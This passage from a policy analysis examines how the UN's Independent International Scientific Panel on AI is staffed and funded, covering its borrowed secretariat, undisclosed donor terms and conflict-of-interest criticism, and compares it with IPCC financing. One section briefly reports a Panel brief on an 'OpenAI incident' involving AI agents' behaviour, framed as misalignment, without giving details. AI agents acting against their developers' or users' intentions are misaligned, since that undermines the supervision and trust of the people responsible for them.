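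The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also attracted many candidates. It received about 65 applications for every seat, though that figure doesn't include people who did not apply because they couldn't spare the time. Some members from developing countries work in rich ones. The members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities, the Nigerian member at a Canadian one and the Egyptian member at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. Others work closer to home, for example at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Pretoria in South Africa. A panel can therefore be balanced by nationality while employers in rich countries pay for much of its members' time.

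### Whether unpaid service protects independence

A principled argument for not paying experts is that funders then can't threaten anyone's income over an unwelcome finding, and nobody joins for the money. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the Report, because one government funds it and a writer might hope for another contract.

The UN does not rely on this argument for its own Panel. Its public explanation of the Panel's independence is that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, with no mention of their lack of a fee. The rule against outside payments is meant to protect impartiality, but it concerns money from governments and private sources and would not prevent the UN from paying members itself.

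Unpaid experts still depend on someone for their income. The UN Panel's member from Meta receives nothing from the UN but earns a salary from a company whose products the Panel assesses. Disclosure can partly address this conflict of interest, but withholding a UN fee does not. A fee fixed in advance and equal for all members would give the UN little power over what they write.

At least one comparable body, an EU scientific panel on AI, does pay its experts. A 2025 call for experts, publicised by Malta's digital innovation authority, the MDIA, offered travel expenses and payment for specific contributions. Candidates had to declare their interests, and the declarations of those selected were to be public. These terms do not prove that the experts are independent in practice, but they show that a public body can pay for expert advice and still require safeguards.

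Payment may matter more for speed. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, uses author teams that range from fully paid to fully voluntary. In *Producing Cochrane systematic reviews*, people involved in the work often suggested funding protected time for the lead author as a way to finish sooner, though they also said a paid author can end up responsible for too many reviews. The AI bodies only partly fit this pattern. The Report pays writers and publishes roughly every year, but the UN Panel, whose members are unpaid and have some staff support, produced its first report within four months of its first meeting.

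### Experts who serve both AI bodies

Besides Bengio, at least three of the UN Panel's 40 members have had a role in the Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Report's advisory panel in July 2025. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the advisory panel.

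Experts who work on both reports can use what they read for one in the other, and can point out where the two duplicate each other. But their time is still limited, and those who are unpaid by one or both bodies have to fit the work around their other jobs.

The Report's 2026 edition came out in the same month that the General Assembly appointed the Panel, so most of the work on the Report was done before the Panel's work began. The two could overlap more in 2027. If the UK commissions a third edition for the June summit and keeps Bengio as Chair, he would be finishing it within weeks of the Panel's next annual report. He could leave more of the Panel's work to his co-chair, Ressa, but the Report has no co-chair.

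## What the UN's regular budget provides for the UN Panel

The UN Panel's members work without a fee, but they need UN staff to organise their meetings and publish their reports. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 but provided no new money for those staff. The Secretariat estimated that part of the new work would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year and could not estimate the cost of the rest. No appropriation for even that sum has been found, so the Panel depends on donors and on staff whom UN bodies lend and keep paying.

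### How a resolution gets its money

Under rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, states must be told what a resolution would cost before they agree to it, for example when it asks the Secretary-General for a new report or a series of meetings. The Secretariat therefore compares each draft with the approved budget. If a draft goes beyond that budget, the Secretariat issues a statement of programme budget implications, which sets out the cost, which departments would spend the money and whether they could free it up by dropping other work.

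The statement next goes to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which recommends how much to approve. In *UN80 reform* (2026), IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, calls the ACABQ "little-known yet powerful" and complains that it regularly cuts human rights budgets. The Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, then negotiates the amount and tells the Assembly what adopting the draft would cost.

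In the last step, the appropriation, the Assembly permits the Secretary-General to spend a fixed sum under a particular section of the budget. If the request comes too late for the year's main budget proposal, the money usually comes from a contingency fund, an amount the Assembly reserves for such additions. The cash arrives separately, when member states pay their assessed contributions.

### Two resolutions from 2024

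The Fifth Committee often handles several of these statements at once. The UN's *Delegates in Fifth Committee Consider 2025 Programme Budget Implications of Draft Resolutions* (2024) describes a December 2024 meeting at which the Secretariat's budget director presented seven, including one on military uses of AI and another on a scientific panel on nuclear war.

The military AI resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and summarise them in a report. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the resolution by 165 votes to 2. The UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) put the cost at $143,800 for 2025, all for issuing one document of about 50,000 words in the six official languages. The Secretariat could not identify any other work to drop to offset this cost. Later that month, the Fifth Committee's Chair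 submitted the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025* (2024), which contained draft decisions on all the pending requests. The draft decision on military AI provided the full $143,800 from the contingency fund.

The nuclear war panel is a closer comparison, because it too is a group of independent scientists who review evidence for the Assembly. It has 21 members, about half as many as the UN Panel, and one report to deliver, in 2027. The UN's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) gives these costs in US dollars:

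| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing documents in six languages | – | 43,200 | 115,100 |
| Videoconferencing for 20 meetings a year | 46,000 | 46,000 | – |
| Webcasting | 5,900 | 5,900 | – |
| Travel for the Chair | 9,500 | 9,500 | – |
| Staff assessment (an internal tax that the UN gets back as income) | – | 5,200 | 13,800 |
| Total | 61,400 | 109,800 | 128,900 |

The Secretariat again found nothing to cut and asked for an extra $61,400 for 2025. This time the Chair's draft decision included no new money. It told the Secretariat to make "every effort" to absorb the cost and to report any overspending afterwards.

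The different treatment seems to depend more on the type of cost than on the subject. In the same package, a working group on cybersecurity also had to absorb its webcasting and videoconferencing costs. Two other disarmament resolutions received money for documents but none for the technology services the Secretariat had requested. A scientific panel that meets mainly by video could expect the same treatment.

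The procedure can also fund staff when states want them. The same set of draft decisions included 15 posts and about $2.2 million for 2025 to support a new convention on cybercrime, and $5.2 million for negotiations on international tax cooperation.

### How "existing resources" entered the text

In paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to facilitate "appropriate Secretariat support" for the Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". He is to draw on capacities across the UN system, including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a forum for UN bodies that work on AI. The earliest drafts did not include the limit on resources.

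States began consultations in January 2025. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of their views dated 28 February, proposed a secretariat within the UN and did not mention money. The first full draft, the zero draft, followed in March, and the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced it in a response, ICC (2025). The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" that would provide the "necessary support", using staff from ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. It set no limit on the cost.

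The next draft, of 15 May, would have added a "Plenary on AI", a new body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June no longer included that body. It is also the earliest draft known to contain the phrase "within existing resources and mandate", so the limit entered the text between March and early June.

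The June wording also had the Secretary-General "facilitate" support instead of setting up a secretariat, changed "necessary" support to "appropriate" support, and removed the three named organisations. He could have presented the Assembly with the cost of a new office under the March wording, but now he had to use existing staff. The third revision added the Inter-Agency Working Group, and the fourth, which the UN (2025) dates to 17 July, kept the limit. The final text differs only in minor wording.

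No published account seems to name the government that asked for the limit. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, does explain why states did not want to give the secretariat to ODET alone, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN bodies were competing for shrinking donor funds, he writes, and some lobbied governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. Governments also wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics so that it would not influence the Panel's findings. These concerns explain the reference to the whole UN system, and perhaps a preference for a small secretariat. They do not explain the limit, because states could have shared the work among several bodies and still paid for it.

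Saving money is the more likely motive, because the Secretary-General was preparing deep budget cuts that year. The clearest public evidence comes from the UK, which pays for the Report. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the British representative regretted that states lacked full clarity about the resolution's cost and said the UK would want costs contained. That does not prove that the UK proposed the phrase, and other large contributors had the same reason to want it.

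Some developing countries had wanted more. Iran's representative complained that the negotiators had largely disregarded requests from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. These included a plenary through which governments could engage with the Panel and fellowships to help developing countries take part, both of which would have cost money.

### The price the Secretariat gave

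A Secretariat official read out a rule 153 statement on the draft, A/79/L.118, on 26 August 2025, just before the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The official said that member states had also received the statement in writing. It appears in an automatic transcript of the meeting, the UN's *General Assembly* (2025), but not in the UN's press account, UN (2025).

According to the transcript, the Secretariat expected the new work to cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 in each later year. It promised to make every effort to cover the 2025 amount within its existing capacity, so the resolution had no budget implications for that year. This is presumably why the Assembly could adopt the text without first sending it to the Fifth Committee.

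The yearly figure excludes travel and daily allowances for Panel members and other participants, because the Secretariat assumed that donors would pay for them. It also excludes many of the meetings, whose cost the Secretariat could not estimate because States had not settled when, where or in what form the Panel and the later Dialogues would meet. The Secretariat promised a further statement once it knew the details.

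The official did not explain what the $60,000 to $100,000 would buy. In both of the 2024 cases, the Secretariat priced documents at about $2.88 a word for all six languages. At that rate, the money would cover roughly 21,000 to 35,000 words a year if all of it went to documents. Videoconferencing for the nuclear war panel was to cost $2,300 a meeting, so 60 meetings at that price would cost $138,000. The UN Panel's calls were probably much cheaper, because a working group can meet on ordinary software without UN technicians.

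The Secretariat warned that its ability to carry out the resolution would depend on having enough cash, "including through voluntary contributions". States therefore knew when they adopted the text that existing resources might not be enough.

### No sign of money in the 2026 budget

The August statement said the Secretariat might still seek a 2026 appropriation for the Panel by submitting a report on revised estimates to the Fifth Committee that autumn. There is no sign that it did. The Committee's agenda, as listed in the UN's *Statements made at the 80th session of the Fifth Committee*, included revised estimates for decisions of the Human Rights Council and the Economic and Social Council, but no separate item for the AI Panel.

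No other source found lists a post or appropriation for the Panel in the 2026 budget either. A small amount could still be included in a larger total, such as the allocation for conference services or the consolidated statement on the contingency fund, dated 2 December (UN, 2025). If the Assembly approved the upper estimate of $100,000, it would be about 0.003 per cent of the $3.45 billion budget.

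It is also unclear whether the proposed budget for 2027 includes any resources for the Panel. In August 2025 the Secretariat said it would review the needs for that year in the proposed budget, if applicable. The Assembly normally settles the next year's budget in the last days of December.

### The borrowed secretariat

In practice, "existing resources" means people who already have jobs elsewhere in the UN. The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations, names 21 members of the secretariat:

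| UN body | People | Work for the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications |
| UN University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| Human rights office (OHCHR) | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

The nine at ODET include its head, Amandeep Gill. Other departments helped with the report too, including those for conferences, communications and maps.

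The regular budget pays for only some of this. ITU, UNESCO and the Industrial Development Organization have their own budgets, so their six rapporteurs cost the UN Secretariat nothing. The twelve people at ODET, the human rights office and the peacekeeping department work for the Secretariat, but the UN has not published which of their salaries come from the regular budget and which from donors, or how much of their time they spend on the Panel.

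In the draft decisions of December 2024, three new statistics and data posts at the UN's trade and development body came with $449,600 for a year, or about $150,000 each. That total may include some other costs, and Gill certainly earns more than a junior data engineer, but $150,000 per post will serve as an average for a rough estimate.

| Share of working time spent on the Panel | Nine ODET staff, per year | All 21 people, per year |
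|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $337,500 | $787,500 |
| Half | $675,000 | $1,575,000 |
| All of it | $1,350,000 | $3,150,000 |

The bottom row is unrealistic, since a rapporteur from the peacekeeping department presumably has other duties. Even on the lowest assumption, ODET's staff alone would cost more than three times the Secretariat's upper estimate of $100,000. The estimate left out these salaries because it covered only additional spending and the UN already pays them, but the work takes staff time that would otherwise have gone to other tasks.

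ODET, which the UN created to follow up the Global Digital Compact, had few staff to spare. The Secretary-General wanted ten new posts for the office. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, the ACABQ recommended against them and considered that converting existing posts would be enough for the office's initial operations. The Assembly then gave the office a scientific panel and a yearly global conference to support.

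Borrowing staff gave the Panel a secretariat within weeks of its appointment, without a recruitment round, and rapporteurs who knew subjects such as human rights and industrial policy. But the lending organisations can take their staff back when their own work becomes more urgent. They also have interests in the subject. UNESCO and ITU run AI programmes that the Panel's findings could support or reflect badly on, which is one reason it matters that the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content.

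### Lending staff during budget cuts

The UN was cutting its workforce while it set up the Panel. In September 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, revised his proposal for the 2026 budget. *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, puts the proposed reductions at 15.1 per cent of resources and 18.8 per cent of posts. In a letter to staff and states, Guterres suggested softening the effect by pooling expertise across UN bodies and meeting online, which is roughly how the Panel works.

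The Assembly approved the $3.45 billion budget on 30 December. Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025) reports the UN Controller's statement that the UN would cut 2,900 positions on 1 January and had already finalised the departure of more than 1,000 staff. The cuts also affected organisations that support the Panel. Guterres had proposed eliminating 105 posts at the human rights office, which provides two of the rapporteurs, and IDPC reports that the ACABQ recommended deeper cuts.

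The UN was also short of cash, so a department could be unable to fill an approved post. Guterres warned in October 2025 of a "race to bankruptcy". According to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025), he also wanted to suspend some of the credits that the UN returns to member states for unspent money. Such cash problems affect the Panel even though it has no budget line, because its staff need to be paid.

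When Guterres announced his 40 nominees in February 2026, the journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read out paragraph 10 and asked him how the UN would support the Panel. Bryce-Pease said they both knew there were no resources, and that the UN was talking of running out of money in July, the same month as the first Dialogue.

Guterres said in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding for this purpose" because the purpose was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the financial rules so that the UN could carry on. Asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations" and that it was not a question of confidence.

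Guterres did not point to any money in the budget. He first said that new funding would become available, which in practice meant donors, and the rest depended on governments paying what they already owed. Donors did contribute, at least for the first report. The secretariat thanked three governments and a foundation, and wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

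The Panel still has to ask states for money. Bengio told the Assembly that the members' April meeting in Madrid had been crucial to finishing the report on time, and he asked states to continue funding such meetings (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, transcript, 19 June 2026).

### The American objection

The United States joined the consensus in August 2025, although it rejected any global control of AI and described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. Six months later it opposed appointing the Panel's members. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and two countries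 abstaining.

The vote shows that the Panel has broad political support, but the United States is also the largest contributor to the regular budget. If it pays late, every department has less cash, including those that lend staff to the Panel. A state that pays late loses its vote in the Assembly only once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two full years.

American opposition could also make it harder to give the Panel a budget of its own. The Fifth Committee customarily decides by consensus, which the Controller called a hallmark of the process in December 2025. A single determined government can therefore hold up a new item or demand something in return for agreeing to it. Supporters could force a vote, but they might not want to break the custom over a few hundred thousand dollars. For now, the Panel has some protection because it has no budget line for an opponent to strike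 out.

### The review in 2027

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at the review of the Global Digital Compact. The review falls in a session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028.

This clause also changed during the negotiations. Under the June draft, the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed". The third revision replaced that with wording close to the final version, under which the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference. This makes the decision optional, but the explicit mention of continuation gives opponents an opportunity to propose ending the Panel. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. Since it sets no end date for the Panel, the Panel would most likely continue as before. The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029,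 well after the review.

The Assembly could use the review to change paragraph 10. It might remove the limit on resources, or ask for a secretariat with its own posts, as the March 2025 draft nearly did. Either change would probably require a new rule 153 statement. By then the Secretariat would have more than a year of experience with the Panel's meetings and could estimate the cost of the items it left out in 2025.

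The timing of the review could delay the Panel's funding. A decision in the autumn of 2027 could come in time for the 2028 budget. If the review takes place in the spring or summer of 2028, the Panel would have to compete for money from the contingency fund or wait for the 2029 budget.

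## Voluntary donors to the UN Panel

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation, supported the UN Panel's first report with money, goods or services. The UN named them in the report but gave no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the Panel relies on one large donor or several small ones. Critics have since argued that a body assessing such a rich industry should disclose more about its own funding and its members' interests.

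### What paragraph 11 asks for

In paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The only specific use it mentions for the money is travel for participants from developing countries. The paragraph excludes no donors and sets no limit on the size of gifts, so an AI company could give money to the Panel that assesses its products.

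The only condition is that contributions "are made public in the interest of full transparency". States added this condition during the negotiations. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June 2025 invited the same donors without it, and it appears in the next draft, which the United Nations (2025) dates to 24 June.

States also tightened the rules for members by requiring candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the 4 June draft had only encouraged. However, the draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the final text refers to all conflicts of interest. A candidate could read that as leaving out ties that only appear to be conflicts.

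Paragraph 11 does not specify who must publish the contributions or in how much detail. A contribution is a sum of money or a service, so a strict reading requires stating how much the donor gave or what it provided. A looser reading requires only naming the donor. The phrase "full transparency" favours the strict reading, but the UN followed the looser one in the Panel's first report. Paragraph 11 also sets no deadline, so a donor who first gave in August 2026 might not appear until the 2027 annual report.

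### The four donors

At the end of the *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat thanks the four donors for their "financial and in-kind contributions" but does not specify who gave money, who gave something else, or on what conditions. Japan, for example, might have paid a six-figure sum or lent an official for a few weeks.

All three governments have citizens on the Panel, with two from Germany and one each from Japan and Spain. This is probably a coincidence, since many other rich countries also have a member but did not appear on the list.

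The donors do not include the United States, China or any AI company. According to the Panel's report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The donor closest to the technology industry is the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

The list leaves out some of the help the Panel received, such as the staff that UN bodies lent it. Mila reports that several members of its community contributed to the Panel's report, but does not say in what capacity. Mila made an in-kind contribution if it paid them for that time, but not if they volunteered or if Mila was counting Panel members with a link to the institute. The General Assembly also left open what counts as in-kind support, which has to be decided before such support can be listed.

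### What the donors' money could buy

When the Assembly created the Panel, the Secretariat assumed that donors would pay for members' travel. The biggest trip so far was to Madrid in April 2026, for the Panel's only in-person plenary before the report came out.

Bengio described the meeting to the General Assembly in June, according to the UN transcript. The members had less than three months left before their deadline. In Madrid they discussed the report's structure and scope and set up an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the Panel's seven working groups. The editorial group then met weekly to make urgent decisions about the text and make sure nobody overlooked a task.

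If all 40 members travelled, and assuming an average return ticket of $1,500 and four nights' accommodation and meals at $300 a night, a rough estimate of the cost is 40 × (1,500 + 4 × 300) = $108,000, excluding the venue and the secretariat's own travel. If tickets averaged $3,000, it would be $168,000.

On these assumptions, one meeting cost more than $100,000, the Secretariat's upper estimate for a year's additional work excluding travel. The meeting's cost is still small for a government. A few donors giving modest amounts could pay for two such meetings a year, and if one left, another could probably replace it.

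The secretariat credited the donors with making the Panel's work possible. That may overstate their role, since the members could have kept meeting online and drafting without pay. But without the Madrid meeting, the Panel might well have missed its July deadline or published a thinner report.

### Spain's €3 million for Valencia

In May 2025, Spain committed €3 million to ODET for a UN division on AI in Valencia. The money is for that division, not for the Panel, which the General Assembly created three months later and which had no members for another six months.

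Some of the €3 million grant could still benefit the Panel, for instance if ODET asked staff in Valencia to work on the Panel's reports. Even 5 per cent of it would be €150,000, which on the lower estimate would pay for another meeting like the one in Madrid. However, the donors' page of the Panel's report does not mention the division, so it gives no basis for counting any of the grant as Panel funding.

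Spain may instead be on the list because it provided the venue in Madrid or paid for the hotels. Either would count as a contribution without using the Valencia grant.

Other gifts to the UN for work on AI do not necessarily fund the Panel. For example, governments may choose to support a proposed Global Fund for AI, which would pay for building capacity in developing countries.

### Where the UN keeps the money

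Neither the resolution nor the donors' page identifies the account that receives the Panel's donations. The money may be in a trust fund for all of ODET's work, in one for the Panel alone, or held under separate agreements with each donor. ODET could use a general fund for the Panel one year and for something else the next, but it would have to spend the money in a Panel fund on the Panel.

The UN Secretariat usually charges for administering voluntary contributions, and its standard rate has long been 13 per cent of spending. At that rate, a gift of $100,000 would pay for about $88,500 of travel or staff and $11,500 of overheads. Some donors negotiate a lower rate. Each donor's agreement with the UN largely determines how the UN can use the gift and what it must report to the donor, so any conditions that Germany or the Omidyar Network Fund set would be in those agreements.

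### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it did not establish the Panel's independence from either industry or governments. They wrote that the UN had named the donors but had not disclosed amounts, conditions, the split between cash and in-kind support, or the interests of individual Panel members. They said this was not evidence that donors had gained control of the Panel, but they found it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

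The critics also have connections, which they or their publisher disclosed. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, according to an editor's note that gives no amount. Naming a funder without giving an amount appears to be common, but the Panel, unlike Tech Policy Press, is subject to a General Assembly resolution asking for full transparency.

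Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a pool reserved for the Panel, so that nobody can link one country's money to a particular report. The advantage is clearest for the thematic briefs. If a government paid for a brief on AI and employment, readers would reasonably wonder whether it had influenced the choice of subject. With pooled money, the Panel could choose the subject first and pay for the work afterwards.

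Pooling would do less to reduce the Panel's dependence on its donors. If four donors gave equal amounts, losing one would still cut the Panel's donated income by a quarter, and a donor that gave most of the money could threaten to leave. In-kind support is also hard to pool, because a donated meeting hall in Madrid can only be used for meetings there. Some governments might give less if they couldn't show voters what they had paid for. The present donors may already let the Panel spend their money as it likes. If so, the UN could answer much of this criticism by publishing the terms of their donations.

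Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate. This separation partly exists already, since the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. ODET also has two people working on fundraising and logistics, so most members don't need to approach donors themselves. In June, Bengio appealed publicly to all the member states for funding, which is less worrying than a private conversation with one of them.

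The article compares the Panel's handling of members' interests with three other bodies:

| Body | What happens to members' declarations of interest |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The public can search the individual forms in a database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Members make confidential declarations, and a standing committee reviews them |
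| UN Panel | Members must declare interests on nomination and throughout their term, but the first report includes no declarations |

Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach for the Panel, along with a permanent committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The committee would probably add more than the database, because someone still has to decide what members can work on after their conflicts are published.

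### The Byline Times investigation

In September, the dispute moved from the Panel's donors to its wider connections. Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, appeared on 25 September, four days after the Panel announced its brief on the OpenAI incident.

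The UN can publish or refuse a gift to the Panel because the money passes through its accounts. A grant to a member's other organisation, such as a laboratory, does not pass through the UN, so the UN depends on the member to declare it. The UN may also need to keep that member away from work on companies the funder has invested in. The July donor list includes no AI companies, but this does not answer a complaint about members' outside ties, nor would such a tie show that an AI investor paid for the Panel's report.

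Acknowledging a conflict of interest is also different from admitting bias, because a member has a conflict whenever they have a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not they act on it. Conflicts are hard to avoid on a panel that includes employees of AI companies. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that members had felt the influence of governments and of a field heavily funded by industry, and had to stay vigilant about it.

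### How far the safeguards answer the criticism

The Panel is fairly well protected from direct government interference. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter its findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN has no right to review or approve its findings. The *Preliminary Report* states that the Panel had full discretion over the report's content. A German official who disliked a finding would therefore have no formal way to change it, though Germany could still stop contributing.

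The choice of subjects is harder to check. Tucker and colleagues asked why the report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that the members chose the seven working groups' themes together and ranked the groups they wanted to join, and that they could all read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. This would make it difficult for one member, or a donor working through that member, to steer the text unnoticed, but it does not explain why some subjects received more space than others. The meeting summaries and records of deliberation that Tucker and colleagues requested would help explain that.

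Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar argument about the thematic brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They objected that the Panel had treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a failure of the model, when the company was responsible for how it built, tested and supervised its agents. They thought the brief gave too little weight to corporate liability, and listed the Panel's opacity as a separate concern.

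If they are right about the brief, its framing is convenient for AI companies, but it is poor evidence of donor influence because researchers with no industry money also study the incident as an alignment problem. The brief also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment, and discusses civil liability as a way to make companies pay for unsafe activity, which AI companies are unlikely to have asked for.

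The rules on members' conflicts of interest have a larger gap. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts, but its resolution does not specify who reviews the declarations or what happens if a member has a serious conflict. Oweke, the former negotiator, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the resolution also provided no process for adopting rules of procedure. At the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES, all member governments jointly decide these rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke attributes the omission to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. The Panel could write its own rules, but its members would then be regulating their own conflicts.

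When the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected to the expert Russia had nominated, according to the UN. He alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained, and the Assembly appointed the expert along with the other 39. A public declaration of interests and a clear rule on which ones disqualify a candidate would have let other delegations judge the objection on its merits.

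The safeguards address donors' influence least. The UN's account of how the Panel stays independent covers members' interests but has no entry on funding. The ban on outside payments to members doesn't prevent a company or government from giving money to the UN for the Panel. The remaining safeguard is the publicity condition in paragraph 11. The UN could publish the amounts and terms without a new resolution, and donors would have little reason to complain, since the Assembly set that condition before any of them gave money.

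## How the IPCC is financed

The IPCC pays for its meetings, travel and most of its secretariat from a trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) but received only CHF 3.8 million, and it covered the difference from savings. The full cost of its work is considerably higher, because host governments and two UN organisations pay directly for offices, senior staff and conference halls, and its authors are unpaid.

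### Support from outside the Trust Fund

WMO pays the Secretary's salary and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) pays the Deputy Secretary's, according to the budget paper for the October 2025 session in Lima (IPCC, 2025). WMO also provides the Geneva offices and some administrative services, and China pays for a junior officer on loan. The Trust Fund pays the other secretariat staff.

Governments host the four technical support units. In the first half of 2025, the physical science unit had offices in France and China, the impacts unit in the Netherlands and Singapore, the mitigation unit in the United States, Malaysia and Germany, and the emissions accounting unit in Japan and Pakistan.

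The IPCC's accounts do not give the cost of most of these offices, but they show that Japan paid CHF 990,930 for the emissions unit in 2024. The IPCC records this money in its accounts but does not count it as Trust Fund income. If each of the four units costs about CHF 1 million a year, together they cost about CHF 4 million, more than half of what the Trust Fund spent in 2025. This is a rough estimate because salaries vary between countries and Japan's payment may not cover the office in Pakistan.

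The Malaysian office gets some of its money through the Trust Fund. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States earmarked a total of CHF 904,508 for the office between 2023 and 2025. This sum makes up almost 9 per cent of the revised 2025 budget.

Other governments host meetings and data services. In the first half of 2025, China hosted a plenary session in Hangzhou, Japan hosted a meeting in Osaka for a special report on cities, and Spain hosted one in Bilbao for a report on emissions methods. Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States hosted the centre that distributes the IPCC's data. The IPCC lists this help but does not give its monetary value, so nobody can add it to the Trust Fund's spending to get a total.

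The IPCC can also be asked to pay for support it once received in kind. For 2026, the Secretary proposed that the Trust Fund pay CHF 300,000 for administrative services that WMO had been providing free. WMO's only cash contribution in the first half of 2025 was CHF 125,000.

### How governments set the budget

Governments normally settle the next year's budget at the autumn plenary. Beforehand, the Secretary sends them a paper covering four years. The paper for the Lima plenary contained a revised budget for 2025, a proposed budget for 2026, a forecast for 2027 and indicative figures for 2028. Governments adopt the budgets for the current and next year and only take note of the later figures. During the session, a Financial Task Team of delegates reviews the figures, and the plenary then decides by consensus.

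Most of the IPCC's budget figures are calculated from standard rates. The IPCC allows CHF 4,000 for each journey and CHF 70,000 for each day of a plenary session. For authors' meetings, it adds 17 per cent of the travel cost to cover other expenses. For example, the first meeting of the authors working on impacts was to involve 130 subsidised journeys, which comes to CHF 520,000 for travel and CHF 88,400 for other expenses, a total of CHF 608,400.

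The plenary adopts the IPCC's budget and invites contributions to fund it, and the secretariat writes to governments to ask for them. On 11 July 2025, the secretariat sent a letter requesting larger contributions. By then the IPCC had recorded payments from only ten governments for the year, ranging from CHF 213 from Cambodia to CHF 244,052 from Norway. Including contributions from WMO, the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and a Canadian foundation, income in the first half of 2025 was CHF 1.2 million, while spending was CHF 2.9 million.

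Multi-year pledges make planning easier, and Skea asked governments for them in Lima, according to the draft record of the session (IPCC, 2026). They also make the accounts harder to read, because the IPCC has often recorded a whole pledge in the year a government announced it. Contributions appear to have reached CHF 13.8 million in 2018, but that includes a French pledge of CHF 4.7 million that was paid in four instalments between 2019 and 2022.

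### What the money buys

These are the main budget lines in the paper for Lima, in Swiss francs:

| Category | 2025 (revised) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary sessions, the Bureau and other governing bodies | 2,114,800 | 2,014,800 |
| Authors' meetings, expert meetings and workshops | 2,859,480 | 4,843,800 |
| Secretariat | 2,881,139 | 3,181,139 |
| Other, including communications, editing, data and software | 2,555,347 | 2,024,378 |
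| **Total** | **10,410,766** | **12,064,117** |

The largest share of the IPCC's budget goes to travel for delegates and authors from developing countries and "economies in transition", mostly former communist states. At the standard price per journey, the 2025 budget covered 943 journeys for CHF 3.8 million, or 36 per cent of the total. The 2026 budget covered 1,367 journeys for CHF 5.5 million, or 45 per cent. Participants from richer countries need other funding, usually from their governments or employers.

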